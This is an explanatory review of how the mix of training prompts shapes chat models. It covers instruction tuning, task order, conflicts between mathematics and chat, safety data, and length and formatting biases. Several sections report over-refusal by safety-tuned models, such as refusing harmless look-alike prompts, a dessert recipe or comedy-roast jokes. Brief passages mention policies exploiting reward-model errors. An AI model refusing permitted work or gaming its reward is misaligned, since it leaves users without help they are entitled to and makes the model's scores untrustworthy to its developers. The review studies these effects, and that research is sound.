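Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic tasks rewritten as instructions, and compared the resulting models with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model's 79 percent of the time, each with a margin of error of 4 points.

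Those figures overstate the effect of the prompts, because InstructGPT had also gone through preference tuning. The version of InstructGPT with only supervised fine-tuning is a fairer baseline. FLAN won 29.8 percent of comparisons against that version, and T0 won 26.8 percent. Even then, the training answers differ as well as the prompts, since contractors wrote full replies while many academic tasks need only a label or a short phrase.

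Ouyang and colleagues blame the academic collections' heavy share of classification and short question answering, and the limited variety of their inputs compared with real requests. The FLAN and T0 models still beat the untuned GPT-3, so they learned something general about following instructions even from badly matched tasks.

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered InstructGPT's scores on academic tests of reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates recovered much of the loss, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and reading comprehension. A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore the scores.

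Code is a counterexample, because InstructGPT could answer questions about programs even though its tuning data contained very little code. It also sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, which were similarly rare in the data. The evidence on code is thin, because the team did not measure this ability and chose the published prompts to illustrate it. The published answer about code is not quite correct, and GPT-3 could also answer the same question about half the time.

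Ouyang and colleagues do suspect that a different failure, accepting false premises, arose because few training prompts contained them. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Perhaps a few examples are enough to bring out a skill the base model already has, such as reading code, but not to teach a habit such as questioning the user's assumptions.

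### Changing only the prompts in reinforcement learning

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated prompts from answers more cleanly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They tuned Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning and changed the prompts while keeping the reward model fixed. They repeated this with four reward models of 13 or 70 billion parameters. These were trained on either UltraFeedback, a varied set of comparisons judged by a language model, or a broader mixture.

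The first target was GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics problems. Using prompts from the test's own training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy from 46 percent to as much as 62 percent. Most of that gain did not require targeted prompts, since about 61,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback had already brought the model to 58 percent with one of the large reward models.

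With the smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, targeted mathematics prompts from outside that dataset gave worse results than general prompts, perhaps because the reward model could not score answers to unfamiliar problems accurately. Adding a missing kind of prompt to the reinforcement learning pool may therefore achieve little unless the comparisons used to train the reward model also cover it.

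Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the whole model. They added 20,000 mathematics and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback and cut the result back to the original size, so the additions made up about 40 percent of the new pool. The table shows how scores changed, in percentage points, compared with UltraFeedback prompts alone:

| Reward model | GSM8K | Coding | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
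| 13B, UltraFeedback | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| 13B, broader mixture | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | −1.5 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| 70B, broader mixture | +0.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

Across the four reward models, the average change in mathematics was zero, and coding got slightly worse. Ivison and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback already contained enough of both.

The same change hurt a model built on Llama 3 much more. Its average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9, with reasoning down from 60.8 to 40.6 and coding from 55.0 to 48.2. The new prompts targeted reasoning and coding, so a shortage of other prompts is unlikely to explain these losses. The policy may have exploited errors in the reward model, or the run may have gone wrong.

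### New prompts and targeted prompts

*Tulu 3* reports ablations of its supervised fine-tuning data, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of the data at a time. They show how strongly chat performance depends on real conversations and how strongly other skills depend on targeted prompts. The "persona" data in these experiments are requests that GPT-4o wrote from the viewpoint of invented people to target mathematics, coding and following exact instructions.

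| Removed from fine-tuning data | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Exact instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.4 | 76.2 | 86.2 | 72.8 |
| WildChat | 7.5 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics data | 12.0 | 64.1 | 86.0 | 70.6 |
| Persona data | 13.5 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 53.6 |

Coding performance barely changed in any of these runs, but none of them removed all the coding data. Each removal took out example answers along with the prompts, so the losses reflect the absence of both.

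Targeting worked less well at the preference stage. Persona prompts for following exact instructions improved that skill, but those for mathematics and coding did not improve theirs and slightly lowered the average score across all tests. This may be due to how the team built the pairs. The rejected answer in each instruction pair broke a stated constraint by design. GPT-4o's ratings determined the better answer in most other pairs, and a rating can easily miss a bug in code that looks right.

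The team also tested whether preference tuning benefits from prompts that the model has not seen in fine-tuning. It compared 100,000 used prompts with unused prompts from the same datasets, and the unused ones did slightly better. For WildChat, however, the average score was higher when the mix contained only reused WildChat prompts (62.3) than when it contained both reused and unused ones (61.6). These differences are small. Changing only the random seed in fine-tuning moved the average by 0.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.6 for the largest. Because both sets came from the same sources, the test measures the effect of novelty more than the effect of the task mix.

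### Selecting prompts by difficulty

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance report that adding five million prompts to an existing pool of one million did not improve performance.

Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 0.5 if the two were equally good. Answers to about 90 percent of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean the model usually beat the reference. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored high because of superficial patterns.

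They therefore kept only the 10 percent of new prompts with the lowest scores. They adjusted scores within each kind of task before selecting, which should have left the mix of tasks roughly unchanged. Selecting prompts this way raised the overall score of the larger of their two models, with about 150 billion parameters, from 34.0 to 35.1 on a difficult test set. In a separate test on the smaller model, keeping 20 or 50 percent of the new prompts led to worse performance than keeping 10 percent.

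Shen and colleagues describe the selected prompts as harder to learn. But low-scoring prompts are also those on which the model is not yet exploiting the reward model's errors, so the gain could come from more reliable scores rather than from difficulty.

### Order is separate from share

Two training runs on the same prompts can produce different models if the prompts come in a different order, and a table of the prompt mix would not show the difference. In the earlier example, a model has a single tendency to write lists, and the ideal rate is 0.8 for technical questions and 0.2 for letters. Suppose that half of the prompts are of each kind, the rate starts at 0.5, and spending half the run on one kind closes 86 percent of the gap between the current rate and that kind's ideal. If the technical questions come first, the rate rises to 0.76 and then falls to 0.28. It ends at 0.72 if the letters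 come first, and stays near 0.5 if the two kinds are well mixed.

Shen and colleagues tested the order of training prompts by starting with coding alone, adding mathematics, and then using the full mix. Scores on tasks checked by running the code kept improving throughout training, but scores on tasks judged by a learned reward model peaked around step 2,100 and then declined. Training on code first lets a developer stop near the peak for general tasks while losing less of the possible gain in coding.

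In the larger model, adding the new training order to prompt selection raised scores by a further 1.2 points in coding and 1.1 in science and mathematics, but only 0.3 overall. Human raters scored the two methods together at 54.6 on creative tasks, compared with 52.1 for ordinary training. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that starting with code harmed writing.

The share of prompts for each kind of task may also have changed. The paper states in one place that the method used roughly as many mathematics and coding prompts as the first run, but in another that it increased the number of prompts for tasks checked by programs.

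*Omni-Thinker* (2025), a study of training on several tasks, also found that task order had a modest effect. Its method predicted that the best order would be code, mathematics, question answering, then writing. Creative writing scored 84.2 with that order and 83.0 when the team trained on all four tasks together.

### Mathematics against conversation

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, varied the mix of training tasks and measured the effect on chat performance. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on WildChat prompts scored by a reward model. The chat score combined two tests of general requests with one of creative writing.

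Models were trained on mathematics and chat prompts mixed in ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1. Mathematics scores always rose with the share of mathematics prompts, but even the model trained on 90 percent mathematics scored lower than one trained on mathematics alone. Chat scores had no simple relationship to the share of chat prompts, so a developer could not have predicted them from the mix.

Training on one task after the other revealed an asymmetry. Mathematics training sharply lowered the chat score of a model that had just learned from chat prompts, while chat training did less damage to mathematics. The first task also limited what the model could learn from the second:

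- After mathematics training, chat training left the chat score 9.6 points below that of a model trained only on chat.
- After chat training, mathematics training left the mathematics score only 1.3 points below that of a model trained only on mathematics.

Cai and colleagues attribute this to how varied the model's answers are. Mathematics training tends to make answers more uniform, while chat training tends to make them more varied. A model whose answers vary little when it starts chat training therefore has fewer good ones to learn from.

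They also found that the gradients, or parameter changes, for mathematics often conflicted with those for chat. To reduce this conflict, they checked each module separately and, where two tasks conflicted, removed the part of each task's change that worked against the other. This raised Qwen's average over mathematics, chat and instruction following by 4.5 points compared with ordinary mixed training. Part of the performance lost in a mixed pool therefore comes from how training combines the tasks, and changing each task's share of the data would not remove it.

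Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found the main loss in mathematics instead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in sequence and tested it after each stage:

| Test | After code | After mathematics | After question answering | After creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 52.7 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| Mathematics | 59.6 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 57.7 |
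| Question answering | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Creative writing | 82.4 | 81.4 | 81.8 | 86.5 |

Mathematics training lowered the creative writing score by only a point. The mathematics score later fell by almost nine points, with about three quarters of the drop occurring during the question-answering stage. A short return to mathematics training restored the score to 66.0 with limited changes to other scores, so the model had not lost the underlying skill.

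The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Ding and colleagues trained on writing last, so their experiment could not show whether mathematics training erases newly learned writing, which is the case where Cai and colleagues saw the sharp drop in chat. The developer of the Qwen model in the later study had also already tuned it for reasoning, which may have made its writing more stable.

A prompt pool or reward that favors writing can also weaken other skills. In *RLMR* (2025), training on a writing reward alone raised writing quality from 6.14 to 6.35 but lowered accuracy on a test of complex instructions from 74.8 to 68.4 percent. Training on one technical task can also hurt another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training more than doubled one base model's puzzle score but cut its coding score from 67.5 to 29.6.

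Averages can hide gains and losses within a single task. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several tasks with one trained only on mathematics, on 30 competition problems with 64 attempts at each. The broader training helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on three. Chat scores average results over even more varied requests, so a model could get worse at personal advice without much change in its overall score.

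### Where coding skill comes from

Comparisons alone appear to teach little coding, so the large share of coding in recent arena votes, about a quarter, may not explain why chat models are good at it. Ivison and colleagues tuned the same model on each of 14 preference datasets, using direct preference optimization. The best dataset for coding raised the model's coding score from 45.1 to 46.6, while the best for instruction following raised that score from 44.2 to 52.8.

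Datasets with plenty of code did no better. Arena votes released in 2024 lowered the coding score to 37.7, and comparisons from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites known for programming, lowered it to 39.6. Voters may reward a clear explanation without running the code. The training method also matters, since reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on a smaller sample of the Stack Exchange data raised the score slightly, to 46.4.

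Current models can instead learn code from automatic rewards, which come from running each program the model writes against tests rather than from people comparing two answers. *Tulu 3* used such rewards only for mathematics and exact instructions and left code for later work. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 57,500 coding prompts, or 22 percent of the total, in each of that model's two reinforcement learning mixes.

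Two developers could therefore use identical preference pools and release models with very different coding skills. A high coding score in a finished model is weak evidence of how much of its preference data was code. To measure the preference pool's effect, a developer would need to vary the pool while keeping pretraining, fine-tuning and the checked rewards the same.

Checked rewards also introduce their own skew. Even if a developer matched the preference pool to what people ask, a large stage of checked rewards could still leave the model much better at Python than at condolence letters. For example, according to the same report on Mellum2, its developers limited multiple-choice questions because too many made the model worse at following instructions.

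Reinforcement learning can also improve open-ended answers when the pool includes suitable prompts. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on chat prompts with a learned reward model. It matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger general model, on two chat tests but did worse on a newer version of Arena-Hard, probably because that test includes a lot of math and coding.

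## Refusals and the share of sensitive prompts

Safety training adds prompts whose best answer is usually a refusal, and a model can then refuse harmless requests that resemble them. A model that has learned to refuse "How do I shoot someone?" may also refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which is a false refusal. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety training blocks over 95 percent of unsafe prompts on two tests. False refusals depend partly on what else the prompt pool contains about the same subjects.

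### How a subject becomes a cue

Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts about poison, and the developer wants the model to refuse 950 of them and answer 50. In use, most people who ask about poison are worried about a pet, a mushroom or a cleaning product. If the model combined the subject and the wording of a request by Bayes' rule, its odds of refusing would be

$$\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{answer})}=\frac{\text{refused prompts on the subject}}{\text{answered prompts on the subject}}\times\frac{P(\text{wording}\mid\text{refused})}{P(\text{wording}\mid\text{answered})}$$

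Suppose the pool has 19 refused prompts about poison for every answered one, and someone asks which houseplants are poisonous to dogs. If such wording is ten times as common among the answered prompts as among the refused ones, the odds of refusal are 19 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the model refuses about 66 percent of the time. With equal numbers of refused and answered prompts about poison, it would refuse about 9 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and a network does not literally apply the formula, but the example shows why the mix within a subject can matter more than the mix of the whole pool. Adding 100,000 prompts about cooking and spreadsheets would make safety prompts a much smaller share of the pool but leave the 19:1 ratio for poison unchanged.

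Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect directly in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove only what made them harmful. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening a cabinet and retrieving documents legally. A version of Llama 3 that had been altered to refuse very little refused 3.6 percent of the rewritten prompts. After fine-tuning on the harmful prompts alone, it refused all of the rewritten ones.

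Adding harmless prompts that carried four fifths of the weight in the loss reduced this rate only to 71 percent. The model refused looser rewrites, which could drop several details of the original, 45 percent of the time, so refusals spread most to the requests most similar to the harmful ones.

### How tests count false refusals

XSTest is a set of safe prompts that look unsafe. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, used 50 prompts from an early version, ten of each of these kinds:

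- words with two meanings, such as "shoot a photo"
- figures of speech, such as "kill time"
- harmless targets, such as killing weeds
- real discrimination against nonsensical groups, such as why black olives are weaker than men
- nonsensical discrimination against real groups, such as why gay people can't time travel

OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories that models commonly reject. It also includes toxic prompts, so a model cannot do well by answering everything. Many studies use its hard subset, which contains prompts that strong models still struggle with. Like Arena-Hard, this subset is useful for comparing models but gives little indication of how often ordinary users encounter over-refusal.

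Results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Xue and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses a lecture that contains none of those phrases. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used a language model to judge each answer and look for partial refusals as well. The model's labels agreed well with human labels, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

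The 2026 rates in this section are for open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that researchers tuned themselves. They are evidence about the effect of training data, but they don't measure how often today's commercial assistants refuse.

### More safety examples in fine-tuning

Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. With no safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. With 2,000 examples, or 9 percent of the training data, the model was overcautious on more than half of the 50 safe XSTest prompts.

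Scores on standard tests of knowledge and general helpfulness barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the false refusals. The team speculated that the fine-tuning data had too few examples like those in XSTest.

Refusals can also fail to generalize to prompts that a developer wants the model to refuse. When the safety examples were phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, the model complied with harmful instructions more often than when the examples were phrased as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in. Safety prompts therefore need to vary in form as well as subject.

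Meta ran a larger experiment for *Llama 2* (2023). It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the safety data in steps from nothing to about 100,000 examples. Safety scores improved greatly, while the average helpfulness score stayed constant. The paper places the experiment in the preference tuning stage, but Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model for two passes, so the results are better evidence about fine-tuning.

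Meta then trained a classifier to find false refusals. These became more common as Meta added safety data, but even with the full set of safety data they made up only about 0.05 percent of answers to ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. In one response, the model treated "sex in a pan", a dessert, as a sensitive subject.

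The largest safety sets in the two experiments made up 9 and 10 percent of the data. Both left responses to ordinary requests mostly unharmed but caused problems with borderline ones. An overall refusal rate can hide this. In an invented example, 2 percent of requests are borderline, and a model wrongly refuses 20 percent of those and 0.05 percent of the rest. It wrongly refuses less than half a percent of all requests, but about 89 percent of those refusals are of borderline requests. People who often ask about drugs, weapons or sex for ordinary reasons would be wrongly refused much more often than the overall rate suggests.

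The right share also depends on the size of the model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety. A developer who releases several sizes may therefore use a different mix for each. Meta also added borderline prompts to Llama 3's fine-tuning data and preference pairs, and says the fine-tuning set was crucial to keeping false refusals low.

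### Mixtures in preference training

Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the share that came from harmful conversations from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. A reward model trained on only one kind of conversation did significantly worse than chance on the other, so it often preferred the worse answer there. For example, a reward model that has seen only harmful requests can learn to favor whichever answer gives less information, which is usually the worse answer to a request for help with an essay.

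Raters judged the two kinds of data by different standards. They chose the more helpful answer in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke harm. In the second case, the reward model was trained to favor the answer they had not chosen. Changing the mixture therefore changed both the prompts and the standard, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

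An uneven mixture harmed larger reward models less. When Bai and colleagues gave comparisons from harmful conversations ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent for one with 52 billion. They suggest that large models are better at distinguishing harmful requests from ordinary ones, which would let them apply a separate standard to each.

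The effect on the policy was easier to see. Earlier in the project, many models tuned by reinforcement learning gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved this. That is direct evidence that the prompt mix in reinforcement learning affects overcautious answers, though Bai and colleagues do not say how much they raised the share or how much it helped.

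Collecting more comparisons of the same kind on harmful prompts would not have solved the problem. A short refusal is easy to learn and already scores well on such prompts. Because raters had identified the more harmful answer, the comparisons taught the model what to avoid, but not how to respond to a harmful request with tact or a useful explanation.

### Harmless look-alikes

If false refusals come from a lack of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, adding such prompts should reduce the refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calls this the most straightforward remedy, but says that existing methods either rely on strong assumptions or trade safety against helpfulness. The results from Xue and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff.

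They trained models on harmful prompts with refusals, together with one of two sets of harmless prompts. One set held about 22,000 general prompts and the other just 248 look-alikes made from the harmful training prompts. The table gives percentages for the altered Llama 3, which they tuned both by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward:

| | Before tuning | Fine-tuning, general prompts | Fine-tuning, look-alikes | Reinforcement, general prompts | Reinforcement, look-alikes |
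|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, OR-Bench hard subset | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| Refusals, ordinary requests (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Refusals, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 25.3 |

Look-alikes reduced false refusals in both kinds of training, but the models also answered more harmful requests. The paper claims that its method brings refusals below their level before tuning. This is true of ordinary requests under reinforcement learning, but refusals of the hard OR-Bench prompts were still more than three times as common as before tuning.

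The fine-tuning comparison probably overstates the benefit of the look-alikes. One model refused 96 percent of school mathematics problems, which should not happen after training on 22,000 harmless prompts, and nothing close to this happened in Meta's experiment. Something else in the setup, perhaps the weight on the refusals, must have made that model unusually cautious. The reinforcement learning runs are more believable because both models answered the mathematics problems normally, but the share of harmful requests answered tripled in those runs.

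Another test better isolates the effect of similarity. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the model on looser versions of the look-alikes, which had less in common with the harmful prompts. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose from 21 percent to 55 and 60 percent, about the same as with the general prompts. So a few hundred harmless prompts seem to help mainly when they closely match the harmful ones. The looser versions also lowered the share of harmful requests answered, from 8.0 percent to 3.5 and 4.2 percent.

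Some of the apparent loss of safety could come from how the team measured it. The team counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, even if the answer only explained why a plan was dangerous.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose 100,000 requests include 2,000 harmless look-alikes and 100 harmful requests, and the fine-tuning results carry over exactly. Switching to look-alikes would prevent about 813 false refusals and add between six and seven harmful answers. That could be a good trade if the harmful answers are insults and a terrible one if they are instructions for making a weapon, so a developer might reasonably add look-alikes for some subjects and not others.

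Changing the training answers can also reduce false refusals, even if the prompts stay the same. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only how the safety answers were written. When each safety answer began with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39 percent of XSTest's safe prompts. It answered 60 percent when the refusal came after the reason, and 71 percent when the safety answers gave only the reason. Reasons that named the requested act led to 80 percent of safe prompts being answered, compared with 66 percent for vague reasons.

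The model trained on reasons alone still complied with only 2 percent of harmful requests on one test, the same as with the stock refusal, though its compliance rate rose from 2 to 6 percent on another. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. Kim and Kim argue that a stock sentence encourages a model to link refusals to surface features of a prompt, because the same words follow every harmful request, whereas a model giving a reason has to mention what is wrong with the particular request.

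In all of these runs, a fifth of the examples concerned safety, yet the model failed to answer anywhere from 20 to 61 percent of safe prompts, depending on the run. A table of a developer's prompt mix would therefore be a poor guide to how often the finished model refuses harmless requests.

### Languages and groups of users

A language can become a cue, just as a subject can. Meta's annotators wrote adversarial prompts for Llama 2 using a list of techniques that included non-English languages, misspelling, metaphor and role-play. All of these also occur in ordinary requests. If 5 percent of 100,000 safety prompts were in other languages, but only 0.5 percent of 900,000 helpfulness prompts were (both percentages are invented), then more than half of the non-English prompts would be adversarial, compared with about 10 percent of the English ones. Someone who writes in Swahili might then get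 a more guarded answer to a harmless question.

If the safety data is almost entirely in English, the model may instead refuse less in Swahili, including when it should refuse. Which effect is stronger would depend on Swahili's share of each part of the pool and on how well refusals carry over between languages.

Meta measured Llama 3's false refusal and safety violation rates in English and in its other main languages, with and without a separate safety filter. Both rates matter because fewer refusals in a language could mean better judgment or weaker safety training. But a difference between languages would not by itself show that prompt shares caused it. The model may understand one language less well, a filter may be less accurate in it, or the test prompts may be harder.

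Some groups of users may also get more false refusals because of the words they use. If a pool mentions gay people mostly in hateful prompts, a model could learn to refuse ordinary questions from gay users about their own lives. If attack prompts in the pool use deliberate misspellings, the model could also refuse more harmless prompts from people who write in a dialect with its own spellings. Removing sexual content from chat logs could add to the problem, because it may also remove harmless questions about sex that would have balanced the ones the model learns to refuse.

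One method that Bai and colleagues explored would make rarity a reason to refuse. They measured how far a model's internal representation of a request was from those of ordinary helpfulness prompts, and used that distance to detect harmful requests without training on any. As they point out, this detects anything unlike the helpfulness data, not just harmful requests. If that data were nearly all English, such a filter could reject a request for a condolence letter in Swahili.

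These effects are plausible, but the experiments described here did not measure them. A direct test would separately vary the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in one language, keep the total and the English data fixed, and compare refusals of equivalent requests in both languages. The same design would work for a dialect or for prompts that mention a particular group.

### Refusals that the developer intended

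A refusal that annoys a user may be what the developer's written policy requires. *Llama 2* shows how the model's answers to one request changed as Meta added safety data. A user taking part in a comedy roast asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes. With up to 10 percent of the safety data, the model supplied them. At 25 percent it objected and then offered milder ones, and from 50 percent on it refused to write any. Meta presents this as the model learning not to produce offensive content, and Meta's safety reward model gave the refusals high scores, but many users would call them false refusals.

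More prompts about comedy roasts would have changed this only if the answers to them contained jokes. If the answers were refusals, the extra prompts would only have made the model refuse more reliably. The caution over the dessert is different, because Meta's policy did not treat recipes as dangerous. Both kinds of response became more common with more safety data, so a rising refusal rate alone does not show whether the policy is working as planned or the model is reacting to a cue in harmless prompts.

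Policies can also cover very common subjects. Meta listed medical, legal and financial advice from an unqualified source as one of three broad areas of risk, and counted some answers as violations because they lacked a disclaimer. Health and finance were the two most common topics in the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected. But Meta told annotators to explain the risks and then give more information where possible, so if a model flatly refused a routine health question, the cause would more likely be a training failure than the policy itself.

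Rewording a refused request can help show whether the wording triggered the refusal. If a model refuses to give a dessert recipe when the user asks for it by name but provides it when the user lists the ingredients, the name was probably the trigger, and adding harmless prompts with similar names to the training data should help. If the model refuses to write a comedic roast however the user asks, the developer should look first at the policy and at the answers in the training data.

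## Length, formatting and tone

A chat model may answer a message about a friend's illness with headings and bullet points, a format better suited to technical questions. One possible cause is spread, where raters preferred lists on the technical prompts that filled the pool and the model carried the habit over to personal messages, as in the earlier example of a model with a single rate of list-making. Another possible cause is that raters prefer lists in general, even when they compare two replies to a personal message. Adding personal messages to the pool should reduce spread, but if raters prefer lists in general, it would reinforce the model's use of them.

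The overall win rate for lists in a preference dataset can't show whether raters prefer lists in general or the prompts are mostly ones that suit lists. Suppose nine in ten pairs concern technical questions, where raters choose a list over prose 70 percent of the time, and the rest concern personal messages, where they choose it 30 percent of the time. Lists then win 66 percent of comparisons. The total would be the same if raters chose lists 66 percent of the time on every kind of prompt. The two totals would differ only if the mix changed. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, lists would win 50 percent of the time in the first case and still 66 percent in the second.

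### Style that the request does not need

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured how much chat models write when a short answer is enough. Their test, YapBench, has 304 English prompts: 60 nearly empty or unclear messages, 126 questions with a single short answer, such as what the capital of Australia is, and 118 coding tasks that need one line. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear, then counted how many extra characters a model produced.

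Typical excess length varied by about a factor of ten across 76 models. Some models responded to unclear messages with unrequested content, and some added explanation and formatting to a single line of code. The test counts such explanation as excess, even though a beginner might welcome it.

The coding results suggest that bad formatting isn't limited to rare subjects, since many prompt pools contain plenty of code. The mix of coding prompts could still matter. If most ask for a long program or a bug fix, a model might answer a request for one shell command just as fully. YapBench tests only finished models, so it can't show whether the prompt mix had this effect.

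Formatting habits seem to develop mainly after pretraining. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell which model wrote an answer from its markdown alone (the markup for headings, bold text and lists). The classifier did well on chat models but had only marginal success on base models. ChatGPT tended to put headings above its answers and bold the key points, while Claude used plainer lists. These differences could come from the example answers in fine-tuning as easily as from preference pairs.

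*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that frequent em dashes and formulaic transitions come from the same learned tendency toward structure as unrequested bullet points, and that they remain when a user asks for no formatting. This would mean that formatting habits spread to plain prose, but it would not show which prompts or documents taught them.

### Length as a learned shortcut

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed how strongly preference tuning could depend on response length. They trained reward models on three datasets and used each reward model to tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning. The datasets were WebGPT, which contains questions with human ratings; Stack, which contains technical questions with upvotes instead of ratings; and RLCD, which contains conversations generated by a program that deliberately made one answer in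 each pair worse.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after tuning | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Wins over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over the starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

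In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer answer. A reward model can therefore turn a small imbalance in the data into a strong preference.

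The team compared answers of similar length from before and after tuning to see how much of the improvement came from length alone. On WebGPT, only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained. That estimate is rough because few answers from the two models had similar lengths. A run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and 15 percent of its gain remained.

For the runs in the last row of the table, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. These runs did about as well as ordinary tuning. But longer text alone was not enough. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model won only 48 percent of comparisons. Without the KL penalty, the length reward produced even longer answers on RLCD but won only 51 percent. Language models judged all these comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues warn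 that these judges may favor longer answers.

The team also removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens and beat the ordinarily tuned model's 57 percent of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still favored length almost as much as before. The three datasets differ in both prompts and sources of judgment, so the results can't show which of these led the reward models to favor length.

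More recent reward models favor long answers less, and some favor shorter ones. *PIKA* (2025) analyzed 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The preferred answers were 7.5 percent longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate won 30.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and two correct ones, one concise and one padded to almost three times the length. For all five models, padding changed how often the correct answer outscored the wrong one, though it should have made no difference. An older model scored the correct answer above the wrong one much more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did so less often, and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

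The developers of the newer reward models selected their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. Similar prompts can therefore lead to opposite preferences about length, depending on which answers the developer pairs and keeps. Results from mathematics are also weak evidence about personal messages, where a longer reply may be kinder or just more tiring to read.

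### Pairs that differ in one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the general effects of rewriting for the effect of the feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

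The choices of four reward models trained on a public collection called Skywork differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of evaluations, compared with about half for random choice. The models chose the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people.

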